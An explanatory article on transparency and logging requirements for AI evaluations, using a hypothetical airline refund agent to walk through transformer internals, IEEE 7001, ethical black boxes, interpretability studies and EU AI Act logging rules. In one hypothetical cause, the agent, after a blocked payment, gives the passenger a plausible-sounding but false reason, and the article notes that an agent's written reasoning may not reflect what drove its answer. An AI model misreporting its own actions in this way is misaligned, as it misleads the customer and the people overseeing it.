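# Transparency requirements for evaluating how AI systems process data internally

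## What happens inside an AI system, and what would it mean to make that transparent?

An AI evaluation is a structured test run to support a claim about what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as that a chatbot answers medical questions accurately or refuses to help with a cyberattack. Transparency requirements are rules in laws, technical standards and voluntary reporting schemes about what the people who build and test these systems have to disclose or record so that others can check the claim. Some of these rules cover only the test, such as what the questions were and who marked the answers. Others cover how the system turned its input into its output. The second kind is much harder to satisfy, partly because of how these systems compute.

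### From text to the next word

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. Most such systems that handle text are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns the probability that each word or word-piece in its vocabulary comes next. The usual design is called a transformer.

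Suppose the text is "You cancelled my flight. Can I get a refund?" A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives the sizes for a small, old model, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each one. That model also adds a second list that depends only on the token's position, so that the numbers reflect word order. Current models are far bigger.

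Then come the layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer does two things to each token's list. A step called attention mixes in information from the other tokens up to that point, so the numbers for "refund" can come to reflect the "cancelled" earlier in the message. A second step, the feed-forward network, works on that one token's list alone. Each step produces a list of the same length, and the model adds it to what was there before. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this as

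$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is a token's list after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what attention added and $f^{l}$ is what the feed-forward network added. What gets added depends on the weights, which are numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. They are the same for every customer and every question. The values of $h$, $a$ and $f$ are new for every input, and researchers call such values activations.

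After the last layer, $L$, the model takes the list belonging to the final token, rescales it (the LN below) and multiplies it by one more table of weights, $W_U$. That yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

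$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h^{L}))$$

The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A sixty-token reply takes sixty runs. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a different answer on a second try, which matters to anyone investigating afterwards.

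That is the whole mechanism, which fits on a page and contains no line such as "refuse refunds on basic fares". If a model follows such a rule, the rule is spread across the weights in a form that no programmer wrote.

### The system around the model, and a refused refund

People rarely use an AI model on its own. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. In a modern product, those components include standing instructions from the company that deploys it, tools the model can call, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that check what goes in or out. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as writing replies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic,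 states that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its surrounding software together.

Take an invented case. An airline runs a customer-service agent. A passenger whose flight the airline cancelled asks for her money back. The agent looks up her booking, searches the refund policy and replies that her fare is not refundable. On a plain reading of the airline's own rules, she is owed the money. So why did the agent refuse? Here are some things that could have happened:

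- The airline's standing instructions contain a line telling the agent to turn down any refund over $300 on first request.
- The policy search returned last year's page.
- The memory holds a note from an earlier chat, wrongly recording that she had already accepted a voucher.
- The agent did try to issue the refund, a filter blocked the payment, and the model then produced a plausible-sounding reason.
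- Everything around the model worked. It had the right booking and the right policy in front of it, and still gave the refusal the highest probability, perhaps because of how she phrased her message.

The first four causes are outside the model, and an engineer with decent records could find them in an afternoon. The fifth is in the model's weights and activations.

The case above is hypothetical but plausible. In November 2022, a man named Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a bereavement fare and relied on what it told him about fares. In its 2024 decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that the airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, but still found for Moffatt. It held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,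 and it awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. The tribunal could decide who should pay without learning how the chatbot had produced its answer, but an engineer trying to prevent another wrong answer would need to know.

### The test can be opaque, and so can the system

Suppose the airline's supplier had tested the agent on 200 refund requests before launch and reported that it handled 94% of them correctly. The passenger's lawyer might reasonably want to know which requests the supplier used, what it counted as correct, and whether it tested the version that refused her client. These questions are about the evaluation, and answering them requires no knowledge of transformers.

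They can still change the meaning of the score a great deal. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the reply will pass an agent that claims a booking it never made. A test can also fail an agent that found a good solution. On one airline problem in a public benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 (a 2025 Anthropic model) found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure.

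The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, notes that "transparent" has two dictionary meanings. A thing is transparent if one can see through it, and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection and free from secrets. The institute wants AI to be transparent in both senses, but an evaluation can easily meet one without the other. A supplier could publish every test question and grading rule for a model that outsiders can reach only through a website, which would let them inspect the test but not what happened inside the model. Another supplier could let anyone download its model's weights but advertise a score from a test it has never described, so outsiders wouldn't know what the score measured.

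### Transparency, traceability, explainability, interpretability

These terms overlap. In its technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025), the joint committee of two international standards organisations, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. Its definitions are a decent place to start.

That specification defines *transparency* as the property that appropriate information about a system "is communicated to relevant stakeholders". A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. The committee's 2022 vocabulary said "made available" instead of "communicated". This small change matters because an airline that puts 4,000 pages of documentation on an obscure server has made information available, but probably hasn't communicated anything to the passenger.

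*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct, from records, how a system was functioning at a given time, though EU law words this differently. ISO/IEC defines *explainability* as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *Interpretability* has the least consistent definition of the four terms. ISO/IEC does not separate it from explainability, but the *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, does. In that framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Researchers who study the internals of language models use "interpretability" to mean the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. This last sense is the relevant one when the question is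 what people can learn from a model's internal records.

The airline could have any of these without the others. Suppose it publishes a clear, honest description of the agent, including its purpose, known weaknesses and error rate, but deletes all conversations after a day. That is fairly good transparency but no traceability, because nobody can reconstruct this refusal. Suppose instead it keeps every record, down to the last activation, locked in its own data centre. Its engineers can replay the computation behind the refusal, but the passenger sees none of it, and if the cause was the fifth one on the list, the engineers may understand the reasons no better than she does. Interpretability researchers might also have found in a laboratory that this model's activations carry a signal for "customer is probably lying", but without a record of her conversation, nobody could tell whether the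 signal was active in it.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, an explanation of a decision need not identify what actually affected it. The specification recognizes two kinds of "reasons": a *rationale*, which identifies what actually affected the decision, and a *justification*, which is information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it did affect it. Putting either into words that people can understand counts as an "explanation". Suppose the passenger's fare really was non-refundable under some clause, and the agent cited that clause, but the false note about a voucher tipped the output. The agent would have given her an explanation in the specification's sense, but the airline would not learn about the false note from it, and the note would still be there for her next request.

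### Why publishing everything would not be enough

Even if the airline published its instructions, code, logs and weights, the system could still be opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms: secrecy by a company or state, a reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the computation itself. The third arises when a machine-learning system works at a scale and in a manner that don't match the way people reason, so that even a trained reader with full access can't follow it.

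Disclosing a system's code and weights ends the secrecy, but a passenger who cannot read code would need an expert to examine them for her. The expert would still have to work out how the weights produce the system's outputs.

PyKale's teaching material *System transparency* lists three kinds of information that make a system's logic transparent: which inputs it uses, how it transforms them into outputs, and under what conditions it would give a particular output. Its example is a credit score computed as 200 plus half of a person's weekly income in pounds. Anyone who sees that formula knows all three, including that a score of 600 requires an income of £800 a week. A transformer's formulas are also public, as are the weights of a downloadable model, and an expert can list the inputs. But no one can tell from the formulas how this conversation led to a refusal, or what the passenger would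 have had to write to get her money. The expert can change a word, run the model again and see how it replies. *System transparency* lists methods based on this idea but warns that they cannot fully replace a system that people can read directly.

Engineers use "black box" both for systems they can't access and for systems they can't understand, which has caused a lot of confusion. An ISO/IEC specification uses separate terms. A *closed box* is a system from which one can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is one whose decision process isn't held in an intelligible form. According to the specification, a structure of millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible. A model with downloadable weights is therefore open but opaque. Releasing the weights is still worthwhile because researchers can't study them without access.

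### Five depths of record

The records an investigator of the refund might obtain range roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Record | In the refund case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The agent handled 94% of 200 test requests correctly | Which 12 went wrong, and whether any resembled hers |
| Inputs and outputs | Her message and the refusal | Everything in between |
| Behaviour log | Also the standing instructions, the booking lookup, the policy page returned, the memory notes, the blocked payment | Why the model, given all that, wrote what it wrote |
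| Written reasoning | The text the model produced before its answer, for instance "basic fare, so no refund" | Whether that text reflects what drove the answer |
| Activations | The numbers computed for each token at each layer | What the numbers mean |

Most of the practical gain comes at the third rung, the behaviour log. A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events, and a behaviour log records everything the agent received, wrote and did. It would show the $300 instruction, the outdated page, the false note or the blocked payment. But it would show only that the outdated page was present, not whether it caused the refusal. To find that out, somebody has to rerun the agent with the right page and see whether the refusal goes away, repeating the test several times because the agent's behaviour is partly random.

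Written reasoning is often part of the same log (Anthropic counts it as part of the transcript). But it has its own rung because only it reads like an account of reasons, and the difference between a rationale and a justification fully applies to it.

The airline need not have saved the activations, the last and deepest of these records. Since the weights are fixed, running the same model on the same recorded text recomputes them, at least approximately. Researchers call this replay. It works only if the airline kept the shallower records it depends on, namely the exact input, every token of the reply and that version of the model.

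## Who needs to understand an evaluation, and does showing them more help?

One document is unlikely to serve everyone who needs to understand an evaluation. The passenger who was denied a refund by the airline's agent wants to know why, and what she can do about it. Her lawyer wants to know who is responsible. The airline's engineer wants to reproduce the failure in order to fix it. Before the agent went live, someone at the airline presumably wanted to know whether the supplier's 94% figure could be trusted.

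The technical standard IEEE 7001-2021 starts from this problem. The engineering association IEEE (2022) offers it as a free PDF. Its scope statement covers autonomous systems with or without a physical body and names chatbots as an example, so the standard covers the refund agent.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft of the standard, defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's requirements for an explanation, because citing a fare clause that played no part in the refusal would not count.

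### Five groups, each with its own scale

The standard divides stakeholders into five groups and gives each group a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5:

- **Users** need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why.
- **The general public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine (level 1), and then what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need documents showing how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and all the test metrics and benchmarks required to repeat those tests, plus the origin and make-up of any training data.
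- **Accident investigators** need records of what happened before and during a failure.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need what the other groups have, plus evidence about the company itself, such as certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment and audit trails.

The supplier's 200 test requests are useful mostly to certifiers, who would have to take the 94% figure on trust if they couldn't rerun the benchmark. Passengers have little use for a benchmark they can rerun.

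Each level is a yes-or-no test: an assessor checks whether the required feature is demonstrably present. The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed products of the time already had, and deliberately set some of the higher levels beyond the state of the art. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Compliance therefore requires very little, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues themselves warn that calling a product "compliant with P7001" without giving its score for each group would be misleading.

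An organisation can use the scales for a *system transparency assessment*, which scores an existing system, or a *system transparency specification*, which sets targets before anyone builds the system. The example assessment is of RoboTED, a fictional talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, which gets levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for everyone else. In the example specification, a fictional maker of vacuum-cleaning robots for hospitals aims for level 3 for accident investigators. It has to explain why it is not aiming higher, and its reason is that the robot will have only a few behaviours and will not learn. An airline could hardly give the same reason for an agent that can write almost anything and whose behaviour comes from training.

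The level of transparency to aim for depends on what could go wrong. The drafters recommend using an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice, since a car's autopilot needs more scrutiny than a music recommender.

### The investigators' levels, applied to a refund

The investigators' scale is cumulative, so a system at level 4 also has everything from levels 1 to 3. The second column below follows Winfield, Booth and colleagues' shortened version for robots. The other two columns apply it to the airline.

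| Level | What a robot must have | A rough equivalent for the refund agent | Does it record internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the surroundings before and during an accident | A playback of the chat as the passenger saw it | No |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Her messages, the booking and policy page the agent received, its replies, the refund it tried to issue | No |
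| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions | An added entry such as "refuse refund" or "pass to staff" | Yes, but only the decision |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Whatever the airline can record as a reason | Yes |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A viewer that lines up messages, lookups and decisions in time | Nothing beyond level 4 |

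Level 2 would catch the outdated policy page and probably the blocked payment. It might miss the $300 instruction and the false voucher note, because an airline could argue that its standing instructions and the agent's memory are neither sensor inputs nor user commands. A version of the standard for chatbots would need to list both instructions and memory explicitly.

Level 4 is difficult to apply to a language model. Winfield, Booth and colleagues note that logging reasons requires access to the internal processes of a robot's control system, which its software interface does not normally provide. In a robot that runs on hand-written rules, an engineer with that access could log which rule applied. A language model has no such rule to log. The airline could save the model's written reasoning and enter it under "reason", and an assessor who only checks whether the field is there would probably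 pass it. That check would not establish whether the text bears on the causes of the refusal, as the definition of transparency requires. The drafters anticipated this difficulty. They asked whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand the behaviour that emerges, and gave deep neural networks as the likely case. They left the question open, and none of the five levels in their table mentions activations.

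The users' scale has a similar weak spot. Level 1 is a manual that sets out how the system will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of it. The airline could write both, although a manual for an agent that sometimes answers the same question differently would have to be vague. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?", and the drafters left level 5 undefined. (These levels are not cumulative, so a designer can skip the manual.)

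In 2021 most robots could not perform either question-answering function. A chatbot now meets the wording of both without any extra work, since the passenger can type the question and get a fluent answer. The airline could do better on level 4 by running the agent on the changed case, such as one with a flexible fare, and showing her the result. On level 3 the answer could draw on the log. Winfield and other colleagues suggested something like this for robots, but noted that a robot that reads its own recorder breaks the rule that data should only flow into the recorder.

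### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford, proposed that recorder before the standard existed. It argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status data. Winfield and Jirotka called the recorder *ethical* because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. Earlier that year, Winfield's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), on Robohub, had listed the same five stakeholder groups and argued that running an autonomous system without such a recorder should be illegal. He later chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, whose levels for investigators break the proposal into steps, from outside events to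 decisions to reasons.

Much of the comparison with aviation holds up. Both kinds of black box time-stamp their records, store them securely and keep only the most recent ones. Both are also only one source of evidence among several. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot raises no alarm. According to the robot's log, the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, its own sensors were producing bad data, and it had asked for help aloud several times. The log contains no record of the fall. The investigators learn the likely reason for the bad sensor data only when they interview the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant as the housing complex required.

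The investigators then test each suspected cause by asking whether the alarm would still have failed without it. Someone investigating the refund would similarly rerun the agent with the right policy page. The group has also staged mock accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers investigated one by comparing witness interviews with the black-box data.

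The comparison is weaker when it comes to interpreting the recorded data. Modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). These include altitude, speed and autopilot settings, which an investigator already knows how to read. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) optimistically claims that a record of internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly, but that robot has an "ethical governor", a separate component whose reasoning a recorder can capture. A language model has no separate component that makes the refund decision.

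How long to keep records is also a problem. A flight recorder can overwrite anything older than 17 to 25 hours because people notice a plane crash right away, but a wrongly refused refund may come to light weeks later, when the passenger speaks to a lawyer.

Aviation has had national accident investigators since 1915, and international conventions govern how they work. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues found no equivalent for social robots in 2020, so the family of someone like Rose would have depended on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which also held the logs. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), two of the main ones draw on news articles and lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

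Aviation also separates learning from an accident from assigning blame for it. Investigators may use what they collect in a major accident inquiry only to improve safety, which makes people more willing to talk. IEEE 7001 puts investigators and lawyers in separate groups but expects the lawyers to draw on the investigators' information. If an airline expects its logs to be used in court, it has a reason to record less in them.

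*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises IEEE 7001 for setting requirements at the level of process without specifying a data structure for individual events. Two airlines could both reach level 2 even if no single tool could read both their logs. The 2022 ethical black box draft was an attempt to supply that structure for social robots, down to the number of characters in each field. It has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional, so a robot's maker could follow the format without recording any reasons. Nearly everything else in the operational record is also optional, apart from the time and a checksum (a code for detecting corrupted data).

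### Handing information out, or letting people fetch it

*Information Flow* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes two ways that information about an AI system can reach stakeholders. Developers and deployers can *push* it out, for instance in reports and model cards (short standardised descriptions of a model), or stakeholders can get access to the system and *pull* it out themselves, subject to protections for privacy, security and intellectual property. NTIA recommends using both and making some of each compulsory. Because companies keep updating their systems, it also wants them to keep the pushed documents current, and notes that stakeholders may need ongoing access.

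The 94% score, the user manual and the airline's notice that its agent is a machine are examples of push, where the company decides what people see. Pull is when people seek out information themselves, as when the lawyer obtains the log of her client's conversation or an auditor sends the agent 200 refund requests that the auditor chose. This requires somebody to know what to look for, and the passenger usually doesn't. She may not even know that last year's policy page exists.

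NTIA adds that both sides have knowledge gaps. The supplier may not know how the airline has set up the agent, and so may make claims about it that are no longer true.

### What happened when researchers showed people more

Most of these schemes assume that people who see more of a system will understand it better, or at least notice its mistakes more reliably. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly on models far simpler than the one behind the refund agent.

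*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these tests, four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance. Participants, recruited online, predicted what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model that did little more than multiply and add. For example, it added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom. Some people got a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others got one that used eight. Some saw the arithmetic (the "clear" model), and others saw only the resulting price (the "black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so any differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

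In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, so in one sense they understood it better. But they followed its advice no more closely than people given the eight-fact black box, even though following it would have improved their answers.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's arithmetic corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US norm, gave the same result.

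In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and showing the arithmetic no longer made any measurable difference to how well they caught the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from how odd the apartment was. So in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a warning in red text about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the error among participants who didn't see the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who did.

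The study tested only laypeople doing one task with one kind of model, so it isn't a case against opening models up. The researchers themselves found the three-bathroom trap by looking at the coefficients, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The coefficients helped experts find a flaw, even though they distracted participants who were pricing flats. The researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them, which in NTIA's terms means moving them from push to pull.

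Experts can have trouble too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income-prediction model with one of two popular explanation tools. One tool builds the model out of separate curves that people can read directly, and the other estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

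Four of the 11 spotted the problem with the ages. Three noticed that two inputs carried the same information, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. They did much better (10 of 11) when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work today, but people might reasonably doubt that without any tool. All 11 had a tool, so the exercise can't show whether they would have done worse without one.

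Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the research, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, despite having a tutorial, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when the researchers showed them explanations doctored to make no sense, though more experienced participants were less inclined to.

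Kaur and co-authors (2024) later cited several studies of practitioners and of laypeople in which such tools did not work as intended. None of this is direct evidence of how well a certifier would understand a transcript from a modern agent, let alone its activations. But understanding an income model with a dozen or so inputs is about as easy as this kind of work gets, so it would be odd to expect certifiers to do better on harder material by default.

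### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes a broader version of this argument. It lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and several apply to the airline. People can see inside a system and still not understand it. An organisation can bury the important document under many unimportant ones. A disclosure goes out of date when the system changes. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody who receives it has the power to make the organisation act. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking *across* a system, at the company, its staff and its rules as well as its code. The Air Canada ruling, which rested on the airline's duty of care, fits their view rather well.

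The usual reply is that nobody has to show everything to everyone. Some commenters to NTIA asked for disclosures tailored to each audience, and the five scales of IEEE 7001 are a detailed version of the same idea. ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of what organisations can disclose about AI systems, and Evaluation Cards, a reporting format with different modes for different readers, also fit this approach. The apartment experiments give it some support, because one well-placed line of red text helped people more than a full view of the model.

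Layering deals well with overload but much less well with the point about power, because the airline will usually decide what goes in the passenger's layer. NTIA's *Developing Accountability Inputs* (2024) treats disclosures as valuable mainly to the extent that they contribute to accountability, for example through critical evaluation. A two-line notice telling the passenger that the agent had used an outdated policy page, along with a right to have a person review her case, would help her more than the whole log. But she would have no reason to believe the notice unless someone independent of the airline could check it against the log.

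## What do laws and formal standards require to be recorded?

An outsider can check the airline's account of the refusal only if the airline kept a log, and the law may not require it to keep one. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, and a refund agent probably isn't one.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that working in one of those fields does not by itself make a system high-risk. Annex III does not list airline refunds. Article 6(1) does not seem to cover them either, because under a 2026 amendment, AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient, with no bearing on safety,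 does not count as a safety component.

In its guide to the Act's transparency duties, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses the example of an automatic system that grants aid to families, and asks what would happen if a family received only a brief "NO". That refusal is much like the passenger's, but unlike the refund agent, the aid system would have to keep logs. Treating the refund agent as if it were high-risk is still useful for seeing what the duties would produce.

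The duties don't apply yet in any case. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to read the delay as a broad pause, and the amendment did leave the wording of the logging articles alone. But it has two exceptions that matter here:

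- A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A supplier could launch an agent in November 2027, never redesign it and never have to add logs. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.)
- For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit several duties, including logging, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

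### What the AI Act asks for

The Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In the refund case the supplier is the provider and the airline is the deployer.

Under the European Union's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

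- to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has changed it substantially since its original assessment
- to help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- to help the deployer monitor it in operation.

The purposes of logging in Article 12 do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The article specifies what a log entry must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, typically by their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

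Article 12 does not list the fields that ordinary high-risk systems must log, so some researchers have written their own lists. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in a company's compliance, offers a sensible reading. It treats six fields as mandatory: the system's ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. Logs that cover only a sample of events, or that do not link events to a version of the system, also count as gaps.

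Article 13 covers the information a deployer needs to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The provider has to supply instructions that include the level of accuracy it found in testing and the metrics it used, so the airline would receive the supplier's 94% figure with enough detail to question it. The instructions must also describe, "where relevant", how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs and, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. Those two qualifications limit the requirement considerably, since a provider whose system cannot explain its output would seem to have nothing to describe under the second. The instructions are for the airline, and Article 13 does not require anyone to pass them on to the passenger.

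Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and Article 26 gives deployers their own duties to keep logs. Six months would be long enough for a passenger who talks to a lawyer a few weeks after the refusal, but it might not cover a court case.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the *technical documentation*, which the provider prepares for regulators and for the outside bodies that assess some systems. According to Recital 71 of the Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained, tested and validated it. Annex IV also requires test logs and dated test reports signed by the people responsible, which is the closest the Act comes to covering the evaluation itself. Smaller companies may use a simplified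 form.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows one team's attempt to comply with Article 12. The team installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records calls to a language model, and can now inspect inputs, outputs, delays, token counts and costs. One comment in the study reads, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." These records cover the "what" in NIST's list of questions, but not the "how" or the "why". The study rates the setup as only partly compliant because it identifies the customer's organisation but not the individual who checked a result. Article 12 requires that detail only for remote biometric systems, so most providers could leave it out, and the study warns that adding it may conflict with data privacy.

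A log can also be unusable. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that logging under Article 12 and human oversight under Article 14 are separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy Article 12 and still fail to support the oversight required by Article 14. For example, if the agent's log reads "call 4417 completed, status OK", the entry is accurate, but a supervisor reading it would not know that the agent had just turned down a refund.

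### The European draft on logging

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The main one is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), which the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the matching legal requirements. Companies therefore have a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it.

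The draft defines an *event* broadly, as "change of states of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances over time. According to a note, an expected change that does not happen can also be an event. This is useful in the refund case, where the important event is that no money moved.

Its definition of *traceability* is much narrower. The word generally means the ability to trace a system and its history. For Article 12, according to a note, it means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for a regulator or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund can meet both conditions, because it is the version placed on the market and answering refund requests is its intended purpose. The draft does not require the account to be sufficient for the passenger or her lawyer.

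The draft also has a table of traceability levels, but it works differently from the scale in IEEE 7001. The provider answers questions about each *hazardous situation* (circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm), and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. The first question is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

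This seems a good way to set retention, because it ties the period to how long a problem takes to surface. But it probably wouldn't help the passenger. The draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property only if that damage can lead to one of those. Interference with rights can be economic, so her lawyer could argue that the lost refund qualifies, but a few hundred dollars makes a weak case, and she could still get the money back.

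The draft also sets out categories of events to log, which follow the three purposes of Article 12. Providers decide which events belong in these categories based on their own assessment of the risks, and keep reassessing that choice.

### The international draft on logging

The European draft relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. ISO/IEC circulated that draft for voting in November 2025 as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and the project listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still describes it as a final draft. The finished standard does not appear to have been published. All the details here come from the 2025 draft, so the final text may differ.

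In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The most ambitious passages in this draft use "can", so they describe possibilities rather than requirements.

**Triggers.** The draft groups the events that trigger logging under three headings. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers things like unwanted bias and *drift*, a gradual change in how well a model performs. Human oversight covers interventions by people. The refund refusal would count as the outcome of a user's request, so it would trigger an entry even if it didn't look like an error.

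A log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes the information that logs must capture. Most of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and recovery. The rest is context, such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields are better suited to recording a server crash than a fluent but wrong reply, which generates no error message.

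The sources a provider can log are more promising. They include communication between users and the system, communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. A provider that logged all three would probably capture the outdated policy page and the false voucher note, and might well capture the $300 instruction too. The draft doesn't require a provider to log all three. What gets logged depends on the risk, technical feasibility and the system's purpose, but the provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation.

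According to VDE's summary, a company does not have to keep logs indefinitely and should put only those it needs for regulatory or legal purposes into long-term storage. The company sets the rules for who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties can get access if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and confidential.

An annex gives an example information model, a data structure for log entries. The annex is informative, meaning its use is optional, so compliant logs need not share a format, as with IEEE 7001.

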